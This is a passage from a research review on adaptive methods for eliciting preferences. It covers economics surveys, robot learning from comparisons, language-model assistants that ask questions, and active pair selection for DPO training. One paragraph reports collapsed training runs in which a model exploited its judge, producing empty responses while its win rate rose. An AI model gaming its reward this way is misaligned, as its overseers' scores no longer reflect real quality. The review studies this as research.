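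The survey could test accuracy only indirectly. People who scored higher on the cognitive test were less risk averse according to DOSE, with a correlation of −0.21, while the price lists showed almost no relationship (−0.04). Among the half of participants who answered DOSE most consistently, the two methods gave similar correlations. Chapman and colleagues conclude that careless or mistaken answers had hidden the relationship in the price lists. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that DOSE's estimate for any one person is accurate.

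The survey also cannot show how much of DOSE's advantage came from adaptive questioning, because DOSE used simpler questions than the price lists and combined more answers in each estimate, and no group answered the same kind of question in random order. Reordering the students' answers gives better evidence, because only the choice of questions differed.

### How quickly rewards lose value with waiting

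Psychologists have tested a similar method on delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. A common model gives a reward $A$, delayed by $D$ days, a present value of

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $k$ is the person's discounting rate. Someone with $k = 0.02$ would value $100 in 50 days the same as $50 now. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, used adaptive design optimization, which chooses both the delay and the smaller, immediate reward to maximise the information about $k$ and about how consistently the person chooses. They compared it with a staircase method, which follows a simple rule for raising or lowering the immediate reward after each answer.

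The study tested the methods on college students, patients with substance use disorders and online workers. The students and patients completed two sessions with each method during a visit, making 42 choices per session. The students came back for a second visit about a month later. The online workers completed two adaptive sessions of 20 choices each and did not use the staircase. The table shows the highest agreement between two sessions in the same visit, where 1 is perfect agreement, and how many choices it took to reach 0.9.

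| Group | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, staircase | Choices to reach 0.9, adaptive | Choices to reach 0.9, staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | 0.961 | 0.903 | 7 | Not reached consistently in 42 |
| 58 students, second visit | 0.982 | 0.946 | 6 | 39 |
| 35 patients | 0.973 | 0.892 | 11 | 27 |
| 808 online workers | 0.965 | Not tested | 11 | Not tested |

Ahn and colleagues summarise these results as a reliability of 0.95 or higher within 10 to 20 choices, which take under two minutes. The students, however, needed 24 choices to reach 0.95 on their first visit and only 8 on their second.

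These figures compare sessions on the same day. Between visits a month apart, the adaptive estimates agreed at only about 0.8. Agreement reached that level within 10 choices and then stopped improving. Some people's preferences may have changed during the month, and the same-day figures may be higher partly because people remembered their earlier answers. The staircase's agreement was slightly below 0.8, and its results varied more. An established questionnaire with 27 fixed questions has achieved 0.7 to 0.8 among students over 5 and 57 weeks. Over longer periods, the main advantage of adaptive questions therefore seems to be speed.

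The adaptive method's posterior for each student or patient was also three to five times narrower than the staircase's. This width measures precision only if the discounting model is right. For the online workers, the posterior was almost as wide as the staircase's for the patients, even though the agreement between sessions was 0.965. The correlation can be high even when individual estimates are imprecise, if people differ greatly.

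All the rewards were hypothetical, and the comparison measured how repeatable the estimates were, not whether they predicted how people save or spend. If the model misdescribes how someone discounts future rewards, two sessions that use it can give nearly the same misleading value of $k$.

### Reliable estimates that predict little

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) compared DOSE's estimates with what 3,000 people across three surveys of the US population said about their own finances. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a recent financial shock, and they held a larger share of their assets in stocks. Measures of risk aversion were generally unrelated to these outcomes. DOSE's estimates of loss aversion and risk aversion were about equally stable over time, so a difference in reliability does not explain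 why loss aversion predicted these outcomes better.

The evidence that the loss aversion estimates are valid is still limited, because it consists of correlations with self-reported behaviour. It may also depend on how researchers measure that behaviour. In the 2018 paper's tables, people who owned stocks were slightly more loss averse than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.06), whereas the later finding concerns the share of assets held in stocks.

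Loss tolerance was also evident in a single choice that needed no model. Offered a coin flip to win $10 or lose $12, 60% of a representative sample accepted, compared with 28% of a student sample. Economists had predicted 30% and 31%, respectively. Eagerness to gamble with the researchers' money does not explain the representative sample's choices, because only 39% of that sample preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. A single choice cannot separate loss tolerance from a general taste for risk in any one person, so the researchers also used DOSE.

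In the slides *Adaptive Experimental Design*, Im (2025) describes wider problems with measuring preferences. Different methods of measuring the same person's risk aversion often give weakly correlated estimates. In one set of experiments, people valued the same gambles several times, and the correlations between their valuations ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. In another, the prices people said they would pay predicted about 72% of their later choices, while simple ratings with no money at stake predicted 74–78%. Im recommends adaptive algorithms to reduce the effect of errors, but also advises choosing a method that resembles the decisions being studied. For a loan officer, that would mean asking about loan applications rather than coin flips.

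### Predicting new choices

Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, tested adaptive questions on new decisions. Their model of risk includes the possibility that people misjudge the importance of probabilities. It replaces each probability $p$ with a weight

$$\pi(p) = \exp\!\big[-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\big]$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.7, a 1% chance counts as about 5%, and a 50% chance counts as 46%. DOSE avoids most of this distortion by using only 50:50 gambles, but this means it can't estimate $\alpha$. The model of patience includes a separate penalty for any delayed reward.

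Toubia and colleagues estimate everyone's parameters at once with a hierarchical Bayesian method. It pulls each person's estimate towards the average, especially when that person's answers provide little information. The method chooses each question using the person's earlier answers and what is known about how preferences vary in the population.

An online experiment compared the adaptive method with an established set of price lists. For risk, the adaptive method predicted how much people would pay for new gambles significantly more accurately, and took about the same time. For patience, the two methods predicted new answers equally well, but the adaptive one was significantly faster. Each adaptive questionnaire took about three minutes on average. An analyst can also use the estimation method without the adaptive questions, so it may offer some of the same benefits with an ordinary questionnaire.

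### Adaptive questions about products

Market researchers often ask buyers to choose among several versions of a product, a method known as choice-based conjoint analysis. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, adapts these questions to each buyer. The buyer's possible partworths, the values they place on each product feature, form a region with flat sides, or polyhedron. Each choice rules out the part of the region inconsistent with it. A good question cuts the region roughly in half, as in generalized binary search, and also cuts across its longest direction.

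Suppose better picture quality in a camera is worth between 0 and 40 to a buyer, and automatic film feeding between 0 and 10. A question that shows whether picture quality is worth more than 20 leaves a region of 20 by 10, while one that shows whether automatic feeding is worth more than 5 leaves a region of 40 by 5. Both halve the area, but the second leaves the value of picture quality as uncertain as before. To cut the region across its longest direction, the algorithm finds the two points where the longest axis meets the boundary, then builds a product suited to the partworths at each point.

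In simulations, Toubia and colleagues compared these polyhedral questions with random questions, a standard fixed design and questions tailored to the average buyer. The polyhedral questions did well in many conditions, particularly when buyers differed greatly and had strong preferences relative to the noise in their answers. Adapting questions to each buyer helps less when buyers are alike, because questions tailored to the average buyer already suit them all.

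In a field application, 354 people answered online questions by choosing among four possible executive education programmes at a university. The study tested whether the method was feasible, whether its questions were well balanced and how quickly the estimates settled. It showed that the method could work outside a simulation, but this is weaker evidence than better predictions of which programmes people actually attend would be.

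In the most widely used form of adaptive choice-based conjoint analysis, buyers first configure their ideal product, with a price for each feature. They then say which similar products they would consider, and which features they must have or would never accept. Finally, they choose between the remaining products in knockout rounds until one is left. In theory, this avoids wasting questions on products they would never consider.

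Another way to improve conjoint analysis is incentive alignment, which gives the answers real consequences, for example by picking one of the buyer's choices at random and making the buyer purchase that product. Marketing researchers compared it with adaptive design in two laboratory and two online experiments, on products ranging from pizza menus to fitness trackers. Adaptive questions with no money at stake predicted real product choices about as well as fixed questions with real consequences, and predicted rankings of products slightly better. Combining the two methods gave the best predictions, but took the longest and cost the most.

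The two improvements seemed to work in different ways. Participants enjoyed the adaptive interviews more, while incentives made them think harder about their answers. Incentives improved predictions without necessarily making preferences more consistent, so a test of reliability alone could have missed their benefit. Adding more fixed questions did not always improve predictions, but later answers in the adaptive interviews continued to help. This may be because the adaptive interviews kept changing the type of task, so it isn't clear that more adaptive questions of a single type would help as much.

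### Answering strategically

If people know that their answers affect later questions, they may have a reason to lie. Suppose someone prefers a sure $4 to a 50% chance of $10. Choosing the gamble could make DOSE overestimate their taste for risk, so that later questions offer larger sure amounts. If the lie costs them the equivalent of 50 cents on the first question but makes each of the next nine worth 10 cents more, they gain 40 cents if all ten questions are paid, or 4 cents on average if one is drawn at random for payment.

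Chapman and colleagues accept that adaptive questionnaires generally don't guarantee that truthful answers earn the most, but they consider this a minor concern in practice. Participants would have to realise that the questions adapt, which they aren't told, and work out how to exploit this within ten questions. The survey also limited the top prize to $7 in every second question to make manipulation harder. In an earlier ten-question adaptive experiment, a risk-neutral person who foresaw every later question would have earned only 8% more than one who chose the best option in each question. Telling participants that they could manipulate the questions did not raise their average earnings, and most said they had not tried to.

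These arguments are convincing for a short survey of strangers with small prizes. They are weaker for a loan officer who answers similar questionnaires every month and cares how the bank will use the results. She may want to appear stricter than she is, even if no answer affects her pay. Hypothetical questions, as in the delay discounting experiments, remove the financial reason to manipulate later offers but not the wish to appear strict.

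When the stakes are higher, the DOSE researchers suggest drawing the question that counts for payment from the full list of possible questions after the interview. Participants who haven't already answered it do so then. Early answers can no longer improve the offers that count, but each answer is also less likely to affect the payment, so participants have less reason to think carefully. Another option is to use the estimated preferences to answer a question for the participant if they haven't answered it themselves. Answering honestly is then the best strategy only if the preference model is correct. A third option is to include strategic answering among the candidate policies and choose questions that would reveal it.

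Payment rules that reward honesty in theory can still fail to get honest answers in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed experiments on methods for eliciting people's beliefs and found that the incentives in the most popular methods discouraged truthful answers. These methods were not adaptive, but the result suggests that researchers should test how people respond to a payment rule before relying on it. In one such check, which Im describes for linked experiments, researchers work out how the answers would shift if participants were manipulating them, then look for that shift in the data.

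## Robots and assistants that learn one person's preferences

Roboticists use paired comparisons much as marketing researchers do, with movements in place of products. A robot shows someone two ways of doing a task, and the person picks the better one. An algorithm uses the answers to estimate how much the person cares about features such as speed and distance from obstacles. People can often recognise a good movement even if they couldn't program it or steer the robot through it. But they can't compare everything. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, covering every pair took 153 comparisons, and the researchers set a 30-minute limit to prevent extreme fatigue.

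In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed the Bayesian version of this method in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. An expert sees two short movements from the same starting position and says which is closer to the behaviour they have in mind. The response model resembles Thurstone's but uses closeness to that behaviour in place of utility. One rule for choosing the pair is a version of query by committee. A slower rule scores many pairs by how much the answer is expected to change the posterior.

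The expert in the experiments was a program that knew the target policy. In a task where an underpowered car has to escape from a valley, random selection needed more than 500 questions to match 50 chosen by the slower rule. Active selection helped only slightly in two other tasks. In one of them, swinging a jointed robot into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough.

Such a program answers according to the response model, but people may judge movements by other standards. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared movements while seeing each one's score. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the lower-scoring movement because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This suggests that the mismatch can occur, but five volunteers are too few to measure how often.

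### Making questions easy to answer

Bıyık and colleagues tested their argument for easy questions on people as well as in simulation. They compared information gain with volume removal, which tends to pick indistinguishable options because it rewards unpredictable answers. Fifteen people taught a simulated car to drive near another vehicle and a simulated robot to toss an object into baskets. Twelve people taught a real Fetch robot arm to reach for a target. In each task, participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to keep their answers consistent. They then answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

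After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that participants said they couldn't tell apart, while information gain produced few. This difference was significant in the two simulated tasks but not with the real arm. At the end of the simulated tasks, participants saw the best movement according to each method's estimate, and they significantly preferred the one learned through information gain. The real-arm task did not include this step because computing the best movements would have taken too long.

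The participants judged movements learned from their own answers, which is better evidence than agreement between two estimates. But nobody in the study answered randomly selected questions, so the study doesn't show how many questions information gain saves. In the accompanying simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection.

Another way to make questions easier is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model the probability of this answer as

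$$P(\text{about equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(a)\,P(b), \qquad P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (u_a - u_b)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in utility that the person notices, and $P(b)$ has the same form as $P(a)$. With $\delta = 1$, someone answers "about equal" 46% of the time if the utilities are the same, and 10% of the time if they differ by 3. The option reduced wrong answers in the simulations under both methods, but the human participants didn't have it.

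Ease also depends on how long people have to wait. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people teach the real arm using two systems. One used five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the arm from a keyboard. The other used one demonstration and 15 questions chosen by volume removal. Participants preferred the second system and thought its robot did the task better, though they did not rate it as significantly easier to use. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the computer to generate each question, which adds up to more than 11 minutes. The researchers told participants what the robot should achieve, so the study shows how well people can teach an assigned goal, which may be easier than working out their own preferences.

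People may also lose patience if the robot doesn't seem to be learning. Information gain selects movements that are easy to tell apart but can all be poor, so a person may still be watching bad movements after many questions. An evolutionary search proposes variations on the best movements so far, so its movements are better but hard to tell apart. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods. Users found the combination more intuitive and easier to use than earlier methods, in both physical and social tasks. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, 2026) also reports that the movements improved over time.

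Some questions are uninformative because of the setting. If every route available to a delivery robot is paved, no comparison can show whether its user minds gravel. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm therefore changes the terrain in a simulated scene. For each version of the scene, it draws several different sets of weights from the posterior, computes the best route under each, and finds the pair of routes with the highest information gain. It then shows the user the most informative pair across all the versions it tried. Participants in a user study reported less mental effort than with earlier methods.

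In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot tell people which feature to focus on. It first uses a few demonstrations to work out which features the person taught well. For example, someone showing it how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to the cup's distance from people. The algorithm keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about distance from people, and treats an apple on the table as irrelevant. The robot then concentrates its questions on distance from people and asks the user to focus on it.

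In simulation, correcting the starting estimate in this way beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with people, the correction and the explanations each improved the estimate, and using both improved it more. The response model assumes people ignore every feature they weren't asked about, so if a user rejects a movement because the cup tilts, the algorithm may wrongly conclude that they don't mind the robot coming close. As in the CRED study, participants worked towards preferences the researchers had given them. This lets researchers check an estimate against a known answer, but it removes the uncertainty people often have about what they want.

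### Assistants that write their own questions

An assistant built on a language model can ask questions in words and isn't limited to offering a choice between two options. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask questions that were informative but easy to answer. They tried three formats: invented cases for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended questions. They didn't use a formula to score possible questions. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict the user's decisions on new cases.

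The study covered three subjects: which online articles a person would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. For each subject, it compared GATE with asking users to write a paragraph about their preferences. For articles, it also compared GATE with asking users to judge existing articles, either drawn at random or taken in turn from 15 clusters to ensure variety. The answers came from 388 people, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method, and each person spent up to five minutes on the task.

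GATE's forecasts were better than those GPT-4 made without any information about the user. The improvement was significant for articles and moral judgments, but for email addresses it was significant only with the invented cases. Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraphs in all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for moral judgments. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than either method based on judging existing articles. In exploratory simulations, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between selecting existing cases at random, by uncertainty or for variety. GATE's advantage may therefore come more from the freedom to ask broader questions than from better selection of cases.

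Participants generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding, especially when they judged cases or answered yes-or-no questions. They couldn't always describe their own preferences accurately. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's forecasts were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though this could be chance.

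The accuracy measure, which is the average probability the model gave to the user's actual answer, rewards overconfidence. If a user would say yes to 70% of a group of similar cases, a calibrated forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. The results therefore show that the questions provided useful information, but not that the forecasts were well calibrated.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace the participants by playing invented characters. It imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral judgments, so simulated users may be least reliable for the preferences that are hardest to put into words.

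Later systems bring back an explicit selection rule. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to choose questions by their expected information gain. In a test on film preferences, this led to better recommendations than prompting the model to ask questions. Language models simulated users with 200 different profiles and judged the recommendations. *GUIDE* (2026) first computes the expected information gain for several types of question, written as simple templates. A language model then words only the highest-scoring question, which reduces computation.

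### Using what earlier users wanted

An assistant can learn more from a new user's first few answers if it knows which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, first released in February 2026) presents CAPE, a method that learns these links from past users' complete preference profiles. CAPE then updates a posterior after each of the new user's answers and predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about.

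Suppose half of past users were casual readers and half were formal ones. A conversational tone appealed to 90% of casual readers and 10% of formal ones, and humour to 80% and 20%. A question about tone yields 0.53 bits about a new user's type, and one about humour yields 0.28, so the algorithm asks about tone. If the user doesn't want a conversational tone, the probability that they are a formal reader rises to 90%, and the predicted probability that they want humour falls from 50% to 26%, even though the algorithm hasn't asked about humour. The main experiments used linear regression instead of types of reader, and chose questions by either information gain or uncertainty sampling, whichever did better on validation data.

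The experiments covered medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning, where users may want the same answer explained in different ways. For each problem, the algorithm could choose from 15 aspects of the explanation to ask about. A typical user cared about only two to four of them. After five questions, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote a response based on the forecast profile. The scores below are averages over the four subjects. A response written without knowledge of the user's preferences scores 0%, and one written with the full profile scores 100%.

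| Method | Uses past users' profiles | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, prompted to ask | No | 5 | 25.3% |
| Same model, trained for general interactivity | No | 5 | 22.9% |
| Same model, trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | 5 | 68.5% |
| Average preferences of past users | Yes | 0 | 75.5% |
| CAPE | Yes | 5 | 80.8% |

The first two models ask questions without a posterior and do far worse than CAPE. Using the average preferences of past users, without asking anything, also beats them by about 50 points, so most of CAPE's lead over them comes from knowing about past users. The reinforcement-learning model is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same profiles. Its training gave it only one score at the end of each conversation, so it was hard to tell which questions had helped. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions.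 When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE changed its next question 39–62% of the time.

Bose and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning model needs from 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions as CAPE. CAPE's advantage over random questions is much smaller. When they kept CAPE's knowledge of past users but chose questions at random, six questions did as well as five adaptive ones.

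All the users were simulated, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. The simulated users had fixed profiles and gave short answers without volunteering anything else. The researchers acknowledge that real users can be inconsistent or change their minds, which the experiments didn't test. A user whose preferences combine in an unusual way could also mislead the algorithm. For instance, it would infer that a formal reader who loves jokes probably doesn't want them.

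### Finding one response the user likes

An assistant may not need a full profile of the user if it only has to find a response that the user likes. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called UserAlign. A language model first generates a pool of responses, such as 20 suggestions for dinner. The user then compares two at a time until the algorithm selects one.

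UserAlign describes each response $y$ by a list of numerical features, $\phi(y)$, and assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of them. After $t$ comparisons it keeps a confidence set of plausible weights:

$$\Theta_t = \{\theta : \lVert\theta\rVert \le S \ \text{ and } \ L_t(\theta) \le L_t(\hat\theta) + \beta_t\}$$

Here $L_t$ measures how badly given weights fit the answers, $\hat\theta$ denotes the best-fitting weights, and $S$ limits the size of the weights. The margin $\beta_t$ is wide enough that the set contains the true weights throughout with a chosen probability, 95% in the experiments.

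The first response in each comparison, $y_1$, is the best one according to $\hat\theta$. The second is the response that could beat it by the most under any weights still in the set. The algorithm stops when even this largest possible advantage is no more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{y,\;\theta \in \Theta_t} \theta \cdot \big(\phi(y) - \phi(y_1)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Suppose risotto is the current favourite. Some plausible weights would put curry ahead of it by 0.8, but none would put any other dish ahead by more than 0.3. If $\epsilon$ is at least 0.8, the algorithm recommends risotto and stops. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose between risotto and curry.

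This version has a theoretical guarantee but learns far too slowly. With 64 features and $S = 3$, as in the dinner experiments, the formula gives a margin of about 1,059 after 199 comparisons. Each answer can separate two sets of weights by at most 3, so 199 answers can separate them by at most 597. This is less than the margin, so the algorithm couldn't rule out any set of weights. In the simulations with 64 or more features, this version reached the limit of 199 comparisons whenever $\epsilon$ was 0.5 or less.

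The practical version treats every answer as correct and discards all weights outside the version space, so one mistaken answer can eliminate the true weights. If no weights remain, the algorithm uses the best-fitting weights instead. Pădurean and colleagues argue that assuming correct answers is realistic for short sessions in which users have clear preferences.

With $\epsilon = 0$, the practical version needed about 19 to 21 comparisons for pools of 20 text responses and 49 for pools of 40 images. Its chosen responses beat the model's standard response 95–100% of the time. The users in these tests were language models playing characters. If every answer is correct, a simpler method needs about as many comparisons or fewer. Keeping the winner and comparing it with each remaining option finds the best of 20 in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 in 39.

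The savings are clearer with a looser threshold or a larger pool. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the algorithm needed about 11 comparisons for dinner suggestions, and its choice still always beat the standard response. With 1,000 suggestions, its choice after 20 comparisons won 97% of the time, compared with 83% after 20 random ones.

The researchers also recruited 960 people to compare dinner suggestions or images of video-game heroes. Half played a character the researchers described, and the other half followed their own preferences. The table shows how often the final choice beat the standard response.

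| Participants and task | UserAlign | Random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character, dinner, 10 comparisons | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Own preferences, dinner, 10 comparisons | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Playing a character, images, 20 comparisons | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Own preferences, images, 20 comparisons | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Each percentage has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points, so the small difference for people choosing images by their own preferences could easily be due to chance. The advantage was larger for people playing a character, perhaps because a short description is easier to follow consistently than one's own taste. Everyone made the same number of comparisons in each task, so the study tested how UserAlign chooses questions but not whether its stopping rule works with real people.

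## Benchmark comparisons in language model training

An assistant can learn something about one user's tastes from a few answers, but training a language model to suit people in general usually takes tens of thousands of comparisons. A method that needed only a fraction of them would greatly reduce the labelling.

Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A model first learns to imitate good responses. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. In the two-stage method, the comparisons train a reward model, which is a utility function for responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly without straying far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and treats the language model itself as the utility function. Its implicit reward for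 response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the response's probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become twice as likely has an implicit reward of 0.07. DPO puts the two responses' implicit rewards into the logistic formula and adjusts the model so that the annotator's choice becomes more probable.

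In most research on choosing these pairs actively, the annotator is another model, called a judge.

### When random pairs are hard to beat

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses as it learns. Their active method kept the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then picked the pairs whose implicit rewards differed most. The random baseline used the same number of labels. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

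Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the largest model won 54.7% of comparisons after random selection and 49.0% after active selection, so active selection did not improve it. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

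The exception was runs that collapsed, in which the model learned to exploit the judge and lost much of its general ability. In one, Gemma-2B's responses shrank until all were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. To detect collapse, the researchers also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On a task about avoiding harmful responses, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another when the pairs were random. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point.

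Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile training runs. The evidence is thin because each average covers only three runs. The 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with a single run losing about 28 points. Active runs also collapsed in other settings. On general instructions with DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random selection. With a stronger judge on the same task, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods.

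The study tested only one active method, on prompts from two datasets, and the researchers leave open whether much larger models would behave the same way. The 20-fold difference is in computing time, which matters most when the judge is a program that answers immediately. If people had to label the pairs, three extra minutes of computing per cycle might matter little.

### Pairs with a large quality gap

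Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested different rules on a much more varied pool and found a large advantage for active selection. Thirty models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. For every prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large judge model decided which was better. The active rules measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. The researchers then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's pairs.

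Three of the rules come from work on dueling bandits, problems where an algorithm repeatedly picks two options to compare. InfoMax picks the comparison whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) and MaxMinLCB search for the best response, so they tend to compare two strong responses. UserAlign similarly compares the favourite dinner with its closest rival.

The researchers' two new rules instead favour pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for each response and picks the response with the highest score, then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in scores. If one response's score lies between 3 and 5 and another's between 1 and 2, that gap is 5 − 1 = 4.

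The table shows the average gap between the preferred and rejected responses on the judge's five-point scale, followed by gains in percentage points. The first two gains are for DPO and SimPO, another method of training directly on comparisons, and each is an average over four benchmarks. The last is for a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. DeltaQwen is a fixed rule that pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's response is better.

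| Rule | Average gap | Gain with DPO | Gain with SimPO | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 0.27 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 10.0 |

With DPO, the two new rules produced more than two and a half times the gain of random selection, while all three dueling-bandit rules did worse than random. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules also produced a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs, so the researchers claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but it also led on the other three. In five repeated runs, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained an average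 of 11.4 and 10.1 points, still far more than random selection's 4.6.

The lead was much smaller with SimPO, where DRTS beat random selection by 1.5 points, about the standard deviation between training runs. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised the gain from randomly selected pairs by 12 points, more than active selection added under DPO. The new selection rules still reached their best scores with far fewer pairs.

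The advantage for reward models is less certain. In the five repeated runs, the reward models trained on DRTS and DeltaUCB pairs gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, almost exactly the same as the gain from training on random pairs, which was run only once.

### Informative pairs and useful training pairs

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why the gap matters so much for training. Their small model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81, although none of the responses used in that training had more than three. DPO had taught the model the direction of the difference, which was towards more headings, and the model continued in that direction.

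Geng and colleagues also trained a model on 21 sets of pairs, each combining responses from a larger and a smaller model of the same family. Performance rose with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback had a wider gap and still did much worse than DRTS, but the gaps aren't directly comparable, because different judges scored the responses and Geng and colleagues' averages include cases where the smaller model gave the better response. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with one of 32 or 14 billion made the trained model worse even though the gap was positive, possibly because the training made responses that were better than its own less likely.

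A pair of responses can be useful for training a language model without revealing anything new about the judge. Under the logistic response model, a judge prefers the better of two responses 55% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.2, so about 45 of every 100 labels push the language model in the wrong direction. When the utilities differ by 3, only about 5 do. But if the analyst already knows that the difference is 3, those labels add nothing to the estimate of the judge's preferences.

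DeltaQwen makes no queries to the judge, so it cannot learn anything about the judge's preferences. Its pairs still gave the largest gain with DPO, but the reward model trained on them was by far the worst. InfoMax often picked responses from small, erratic models because their quality was hard to predict. Training on its pairs, by contrast, produced a poor language model but a reward model at least as good as the one from random pairs. With a third training method, IPO, the InfoMax pairs cut the language model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 75.8% to 0.1%.

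Researchers have begun to distinguish active methods tied to training a language model from those meant to estimate preferences, as in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026). The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly contrasts selecting pairs in which one response is clearly better with selecting cases where the model is unsure.

An algorithm can also train on pairs other than the ones it queries. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) generate 16 responses to each prompt and query the pair on which 100 versions of a reward model disagree most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." made the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral" the most informative. After updating the reward model with the answer, the algorithm trains the language model on the queried pair and on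 the pair with the largest gap in estimated reward.

With fewer than 20,000 simulated human choices, this algorithm matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Active selection explains only part of this tenfold saving, because the conventional method took all its responses from the starting model and never refreshed them. An online version that queried random pairs also did much better than the conventional method. The researchers project a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices by extending the fitted curves well beyond the data.

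### Choosing prompts by preference variance

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts instead of pairs. They generate several responses to a prompt and use a reward model to estimate the probability $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. The prompt's preference variance is the average of $(p_{ij} - 0.5)^2$ over all pairs. The variance is zero if all the responses are equally good, and 0.08 if half are good, half are bad, and a good one beats a bad one 90% of the time.

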